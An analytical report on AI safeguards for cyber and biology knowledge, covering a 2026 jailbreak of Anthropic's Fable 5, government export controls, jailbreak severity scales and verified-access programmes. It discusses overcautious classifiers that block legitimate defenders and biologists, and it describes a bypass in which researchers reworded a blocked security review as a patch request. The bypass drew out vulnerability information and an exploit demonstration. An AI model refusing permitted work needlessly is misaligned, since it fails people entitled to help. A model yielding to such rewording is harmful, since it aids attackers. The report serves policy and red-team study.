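All three descriptions may refer to the same code. The best way to test a security patch is to attack the program before and after installing it, and check that the attack works the first time and fails the second. A good test script can therefore contain a working exploit, which anyone could use against an unpatched system. Both Moussouris's term for the script, a test, and Amazon's, a proof of concept, are reasonable.

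### Whether it was a jailbreak

The technique was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Fable's safeguards had blocked a security review and the researchers got much of the same information by asking for something else. Anthropic calls it a bypass, though a minor one. Moussouris denies that it bypassed any guardrail. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Kahn explains that the technique could still interest an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so its patches reveal where the flaws are.

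More importantly, she claims that nobody can remove this ability without harming defence. This is persuasive when applied to the model itself. A model that fixes bugs well must be able to recognise them, and one trained to ignore security flaws would help programmers ship vulnerable software. The claim is weaker against a safety classifier, which leaves the ability in the model and only stops some people from using it. A classifier can still block defenders by mistake, but the harm depends on how often it does so.

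Anthropic argued that the researchers had gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It gave the same material to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable.

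Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, so outside support matters. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at the start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code in much the same way. Stamos had also spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, and told Axios that Amazon's findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed, but by Moussouris's account her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the signatures are better evidence of the profession's view of the controls than of what the researchers found.

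Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the output was harmless, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Known and planted flaws suit experiments because researchers can check the answers, but they are often flaws that many models can find. A serious attacker would submit code whose flaws nobody had found. If Fable had patched a flaw that only a model of its class could spot, the same simple request would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to withhold. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it describes no test of the technique on harder code.

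### The reasons given by the government and Amazon

Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. An administration official said that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its own national security apparatus was ready. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Axios also mentions reported concerns about Chinese access to Mythos.

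If these sources are right, Anthropic judged the danger by the flaws and the exploit that the researchers had obtained, while officials seem to have judged it by what the model behind the safeguards could do. Anthropic had described that model as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", and Fable differs from it only in its safeguards. A simple rewording got past one of those safeguards within three days of release, so it was reasonable to wonder what a more determined person could get.

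That was a good reason for urgent testing and perhaps for a short pause, but export controls were a strange remedy because they sort users by nationality. As written, the order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable while barring a British hospital's security team. It also covered Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners had.

Moussouris had dealt with a similar problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served in the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the agreement and won exemptions for defensive work. Fable differs in that it is a service its owner can monitor and switch off, but in both cases the rules cut off defenders whom nobody had meant to target.

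Politics may also have influenced the decision. Kahn reports that an unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made the dispute worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". If so, the decision was based partly on something unrelated to how dangerous the technique was.

Amazon has said very little on the record. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on potential security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Axios' sources say that Amazon made the call. Its motive is also unclear. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a suspension. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic its findings.

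### The new classifier and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that very rarely the model may still give information, but with too little detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

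The 99% figure applies to one technique as one report described it. It doesn't cover the other wordings an attacker will try after reading that the technique no longer works.

Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no number. Even a small increase would be noticeable. If the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of coding requests, a programmer who sends 200 a day would be interrupted about once more each day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained at launch that Fable was too restrictive. The new classifier seems to have extended that problem to programmers whose work has little to do with security.

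Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, if blocking one known technique counts as a fix. She was at least partly right about the harm to defence, because Anthropic reports that the change hinders ordinary debugging, which defenders also do.

It is also unclear how much protection the classifier adds against this technique. When it blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Unless Opus's safeguards block the request, someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might get nearly the same result from the weaker model. The classifier therefore helps mainly with code in which Fable would find flaws that Opus would miss. Defenders lose only Fable's advantage over Opus,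 which is much less than they would lose from a flat refusal, though that advantage may be the whole reason a security team is paying for Fable.

Stamos had warned that the government was setting a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders already relied on. This happened on a small scale, because Anthropic now blocks something it still describes as routine defensive work. Anthropic doesn't say that the government demanded the classifier in return for lifting the controls, though the timing makes that plausible.

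Fable did well in independent testing a month later. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable after the repair, so the result can't establish how the June version would have done, but it suggests that the government's directive had applied to a company whose safeguards were among the strongest on the market.

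### How a wide safety margin produces minor jailbreaks

The safety margin consists of requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that reaches only the margin does little damage. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June in this minor category. It usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low or moderate in severity, since an attacker who can do only one thing is still far from a complete attack. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable, although expert testers were still looking.

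As a precaution, Anthropic blocks many requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find. This margin works as a buffer, but it also increases the number of possible jailbreaks. With a narrower margin, Fable might have agreed to review the code when Amazon's researchers first asked. They would then have found the same flaws without bypassing a safeguard, so there would have been no jailbreak to report. If governments react to every bypass regardless of what it unblocks, a provider can reduce its risk of punishment by blocking less.

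Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as minor, but its own policy lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block, and the researchers did obtain an exploit demonstration. Anthropic replies that this was a borderline case and that every other model it tested could do the same. This is a good reason to consider the result harmless, but it doesn't show that the request fell within the safety margin. Participants in the June dispute often confused how far a request lies beyond the boundary with how much an attacker gains from the answer.

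### The effect on attackers and defenders

The suspension probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive work, and even the first US organisations to get it back waited two weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign partners at the end of June. Attackers lost Fable 5, a heavily guarded model that had been on sale for less than four days. In its later threat report, which covered the period to August, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on either model.

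This supports the claim that taking a model away from everyone is bad for defence. It only weakly supports the claim that safeguards are bad for defence, because safeguards are meant to separate legitimate users from malicious ones, and the suspension cut off both.

The size of the loss is unknown. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models, so they lost only what the withdrawn models could do beyond these, for less than three weeks. Measuring the loss would require comparing the flaws they found and fixed in those weeks with the flaws they would have found and fixed with the withdrawn models, which can only be guessed. The new classifier may well do defenders more harm in the long run, since its effects continue after the suspension.

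The circumstances were also unusual. Fable was the first model of its class on general sale, and Axios describes a long-running battle between Anthropic and the administration over what the company's models could do. The case shows that a harmless bypass can lead to a withdrawal, and that legitimate users can lose the model and then face more false positives when it returns. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, or whether another company would have received the same treatment.

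### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, companies don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

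Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts, and whose misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the model also produces many useless answers, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

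Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. This means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that is useful to expert hackers but takes hours of careful prompting would score high for gain and low for ease.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets 0.

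The four scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed one devastating flaw in widely used software, if the company can't quickly block the technique, or if attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks.

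Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and this helps to explain why the draft adds the scores. Suppose that each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor, k. Then

danger = k^gain × k^breadth × k^ease × k^discoverability = k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. If k were 3, for example, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous. The formula fails, however, when the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. The danger should then be about zero, but k^0 is 1, and a famous, easy technique could still get a high total from the other three axes. Anthropic deals with this through a special rule. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

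Amazon's finding would probably fall under this rule. The technique would now score high on discoverability, because newspapers have described it, and it worked on several flaws. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Fable did in the report, the gain is 0 and the other axes don't matter. So the scale would have supported Anthropic's position in June, which is unsurprising given who drafted it. An official who thought the technique might work on harder flaws would give it a higher gain. The two sides would still disagree, but they would at least know which experiment could settle the question.

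### Scores that fall over time

A jailbreak's score depends on the date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 scores zero today because the tools it is compared with have improved.

Capability gain is thus closely related to the gap between the best closed model and the best substitute. As open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of a given closed model should become less severe. A jailbreak of Fable that gave a large advantage in June could give a much smaller one after the release of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. By the same reasoning, a provider should be able to narrow its safety margin over time and refuse fewer defenders, though the draft doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so.

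A moving baseline could also give each company less reason to fix its own safeguards. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can already get its help, so the same help from a better-guarded model adds little. Counting the jailbroken model as an available tool would therefore lower every other model's score. The lower scores would accurately describe what attackers gain, but if companies neglected their safeguards as a result, all the models might become easier to misuse.

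### The Frontier Model Forum's first version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws, and finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the framework.

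| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
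| Combining the scores | Adds all four | Groups them into severity and likelihood, then adds the two |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The ceiling is probably the most useful change. Anthropic's draft treats capability gain differently from the other factors only when it is zero, so a jailbreak with a tiny gain could still get a high total by being broad, easy and well known. Under version 1.0, a small gain limits the rating however easy the jailbreak is to find. The floor should stop a jailbreak with a large gain from getting a low rating just because few people know about it. Separating severity from likelihood also makes it easier to see why a jailbreak received its rating.

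The Forum's other axes are scope, deployment and discovery. For scope, a jailbreak scores 0 if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For deployment, it scores 0 if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can use the jailbreak to automate an attack. For discovery, it scores 0 if finding it takes large amounts of money, privileged access or special infrastructure.

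The company should still handle a jailbreak with a gain of zero under its normal policies. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model jailbroken into running a denial-of-service attack. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the model's attack is better than one an attacker could buy.

Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari also describes Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. This is sensible after an attack, but companies also need to rate jailbreaks that nobody has used yet, which requires estimating their consequences.

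Security practitioners had wanted a proposal like Anthropic's. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written about it in July, argues that companies need a standard way to discuss severity when they can never fully solve a class of security problem, which the software industry took two decades to learn about vulnerabilities.

Other critics worry more about who applies the ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, written before version 1.0, Gleave describes his experience of reporting jailbreaks as the head of FAR.AI. He and his co-authors say that AI companies listen but dispute the severity, decide for themselves how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act on any finding. A shared scale should make disputes over severity easier to resolve, since a researcher and a company would at least be arguing about the same four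 scores, but a scale alone doesn't stop companies from setting their own timelines or oblige them to act on findings.

Even the scores may be hard for outsiders to check. To decide whether a jailbreak deserves a 3 for capability gain, an assessor has to compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, which normally only the provider and its chosen testers can run. Government testers could make this comparison more credibly. Since the suspension, Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt reports of significant jailbreaks. Testers with such access could have tried Amazon's technique on harder code, with and without the safeguards, before anyone decided to withdraw the model.

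## Evidence from biology: where the balance may differ

The argument that safeguards favour attackers doesn't depend on anything specific to computers, so it should also hold in other fields where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. Biology is a good test because providers restrict it even more heavily than cybersecurity. The two fields may differ in how many legitimate users need the blocked answers, what substitutes attackers have, how quickly defenders can turn knowledge into protection, and how bad the worst outcome could be.

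### Who needs the blocked answers

Unlike security professionals, most people who ask a model about biology don't need dangerous-looking material. They want to understand a blood test or pass an exam, and the answers wouldn't help someone make a weapon. It should therefore be easier to make a filter both strict and selective in biology, at least for the general public.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The system passed their questions to a weaker Opus model. In a guest post on Cremieux's site, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that such safeguards would stop people asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic confirms this, listing symptoms, lab results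 and educational questions among the topics a later update unblocked. The biologist also guessed that a history of interest in biology could be enough to get every question refused.

A more precise filter would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology questions triggered about 85% fewer handovers to the weaker model in its tests.

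If the mix of questions stayed the same, Anthropic now lets Fable answer about 85% of the biology requests it handed over at launch. The figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filter still blocks, and a virologist may have noticed little change. The next table compares the update with the changes to the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
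|---|---|---|
| Opened to all users since launch | Finding software vulnerabilities | Everyday health and educational questions, more clinical tasks |
| Still handed to an Opus model | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws | Research and development in the life sciences, including virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Reported reduction | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | About 85% fewer handovers |

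Anthropic opened a dual-use activity in cybersecurity to everyone, but in biology it opened only what it considers benign. It evidently thinks the balance between attackers and defenders differs between the two fields.

Specialists face much the same problem in both fields. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started with toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

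The help that blocked researchers lose could be valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. But blocked researchers can still use Opus, which contributed to the earlier results in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

### A laboratory trial with novices

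Supporters of safeguards often say that beginners would gain the most from an unguarded model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

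The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The comparison group had the internet, so the trial measures how much capability participants gained beyond what existing tools provide.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the numbers equal, so the difference means very little. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though even this could be due to chance.

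So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with a model, but the true figure might be from 15% to 52%. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without.

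The models' weaknesses help to explain the small effect. On one of the harder tasks they often gave wrong answers, which novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

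A safeguard that kept beginners from getting help from mid-2025 models would therefore probably have made little difference to most beginners. This is evidence against the idea that beginners have the most to lose from being denied help, at least when the work requires hands-on skill. It also suggests that beginners posed less danger than the models' high scores on biology tests implied.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A doubling could matter a great deal if even one success would be a disaster. But the researchers gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

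Newer models are also much stronger. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models. The trial included Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

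### What a stronger model does for experts

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to determine whether Mythos 5 passes this threshold but treats it as having done so. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of it, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. Anthropic says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase their chances of success.

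The strongest piece of evidence came from an exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical plant disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert on language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that their plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

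With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were pure luck. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how much better than the generalists the specialists would have done without it. The result is a reason to worry, but it doesn't measure how far a model can replace an expert.

A separate trial was more reassuring. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found the model too optimistic and said it sometimes continued with plans after identifying their flaws. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict on both thresholds, again "with some uncertainty".

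In the chemistry tests, users with more expertise got more out of the model, and Cisco Talos found the same pattern among hackers. If the pattern holds in biology, a trial of novices misses much of the danger, and the safeguards have to stop people whose requests look like those of legitimate scientists. The legitimate scientists blocked by mistake will then mostly be specialists too.

The most powerful attackers may also be able to avoid the safeguards altogether. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, but it doesn't think such states are prioritizing this.

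### Whether attackers have substitutes

A safeguard does little to hinder an attacker who can switch to a good substitute for the protected model. Several organisations have compared open-weight and closed models at hacking. For biology, the misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report give some indirect evidence.

Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes two cases that support different conclusions. In one, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request to write a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent refused prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. Switching to another model was evidently easy, but it is unclear from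 this case whether the other models gave useful answers.

In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. The weaker models helped mainly with data analysis and study design, and Anthropic estimates that they added little. If so, the safeguards worked as their supporters hope, by leaving the user with a less capable tool. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the researcher was still able to use the weaker models for weeks.

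A biological attacker also needs things that no model can supply, such as materials, equipment and practical skill, so society has other chances to stop an attack. Those defenses have gaps too, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to some in the screening of DNA orders and in US federal rules on risky research.

### How fast defence works and how bad failure could be

Mozilla could send out its Firefox fixes over the internet, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes a warning, credited to the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, that drug and vaccine supply chains depend on raw materials from overseas and that trust in public health institutions is declining. A few months' head start, though useful to a browser maker, may therefore achieve little against a new pathogen.

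Slow defence makes a leak of dangerous knowledge harder to repair, which favours strict blocking. But protection against a future outbreak also has to start years ahead, so refusing researchers today could leave people less protected much later. Still, a single refusal probably matters less to a researcher than to an incident responder, who may have only hours. Anthropic says many of the delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability, and a better model wouldn't remove those delays.

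Biology probably differs most from cybersecurity in how bad the worst outcome could be. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes AI-assisted pathogens as among experts' gravest concerns about AI, but adds that past examples have mostly come from research settings rather than the real world. A cyberattack on hospitals or power supplies can also kill people, but it doesn't spread from person to person as a pathogen can.

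The case for accepting many false positives follows from a simple calculation. A safeguard is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of disaster by at least

yearly cost of wrongful blocks ÷ cost of the disaster

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider wrongly blocks ten million biology requests a year and that each block costs the user $10, for a total of $100 million. If a biological disaster would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard breaks even by reducing the yearly chance of one by 0.01 percentage points. For a cyberattack that would cost $1 billion, it would have to reduce the chance by 10 percentage points.

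This is a good argument for some overblocking in biology, but it can make almost any amount of blocking seem justified if the imagined disaster is large enough, and nobody knows how much a given safeguard reduces the risk. The cost estimate is also too low if blocking delays useful research. If it delayed treatments and vaccines worth $10 billion a year, the safeguard would have to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by about one in 100 to be worthwhile. That is much harder to believe of a filter that the most capable attackers may be able to avoid.

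### The cost to vaccine research and surveillance

Critics of strict blocking say that the research it stops is often protective. The genetic studies in the bird flu case, for instance, can help scientists recognise natural strains that might cause a pandemic. The virologist Kristian Andersen regards many of the experiments in Anthropic's five cases as basic biology, according to the Greek Dnews article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. An academic whom Wain-Hobson quotes worries that companies can now decide whether research should go on, and can "just shut it down".

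Wain-Hobson replies that the people in all five cases hid their identities and tried to get round the restrictions, which conscientious researchers wouldn't do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic restricts access by region, so an honest scientist in an excluded country also has to evade its controls to use Claude. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks it impossible to tell from the report whether any of the work was connected to a weapons programme.

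Some malicious requests are easier to recognise. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that someone asked Google's Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. A filter can block that request without affecting vaccine research. The disagreement is about requests like the grant application, where a company must judge the institution and purpose as well as the text.

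Providers have begun to do this through verified access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. OpenAI's programme admits selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. A vaccine researcher at a small foreign laboratory could easily fall outside both programmes.

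## Verified access for defenders: the programmes and what users report

Attackers and defenders can both claim to have permission, so useful evidence about who is asking has to come from outside the prompt, such as from a passport, a company register or a record of published work. OpenAI and Anthropic collect this evidence through verified access programmes and loosen their cyber safeguards for users who pass the checks.

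Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 security users, of whom 1,000 are attackers, and its programme admits 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers (these numbers are invented). Inside the programme, about one user in 30,000 is an attacker, so the provider can use a very loose filter. Outside it, the share of attackers rises from 0.1% to 0.24%, because most defenders have left and most attackers have stayed. Verification therefore gives the provider a better reason to be strict with everyone else, including the roughly 400,000 defenders who didn't get in.

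### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It offered individuals an automated identity check that led to fewer refusals, and gave a small set of organisations more permissive models. In April OpenAI added more tiers, and the highest came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, admitted users still may not steal data, create malware or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

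The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes how the tiers differed in May. When a user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw, the public model refused and the middle tier wrote one. GPT-5.5-Cyber also used the exploit to take over a test server.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, who can use it to find vulnerabilities, analyse malware, respond to incidents and check patches. Daybreak Red covers exploit validation, security testing and advanced vulnerability research, and includes OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

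Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities and the work they plan to do. It also weighs proof of identity, the risk involved and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part, a figure that doesn't separate Blue from Red.

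What an approved user gets depends on the model. The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
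| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

When Blue launched in August, it loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest frontier model. By the end of November, Blue alone made no difference on any version of Astra, so an independent researcher who has passed OpenAI's checks normally gets the same refusals from Astra as someone who hasn't. The limit is understandable because OpenAI treats Astra's cyber abilities as more dangerous than those of its predecessors, but it leaves individual defenders with weaker models.

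OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a limited number of Red customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent. Customers must meet extra identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

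### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group in Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a wider release would need highly robust safeguards, and that the company knew of no AI developer that had built them. In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It didn't name the new members but said they included power, healthcare and communications organisations.

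The company also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced blocking on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was combining the two programmes. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's applicant help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

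| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security | Proof of a professional record, stricter account security, background checks on staff | In-depth review together with the US government |
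| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. In the Red Team tier, it also blocks, in real time, ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic's help page doesn't give the number of members in any tier.

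The checks cover the tester much more thoroughly than the individual test. An in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approval for each test. A verified firm has a reputation to lose, so a false confirmation is riskier for it than for an anonymous user. Its confirmation is therefore better evidence than a typed claim, but weaker than the proof of authorisation for particular work that Sun and colleagues recommend.

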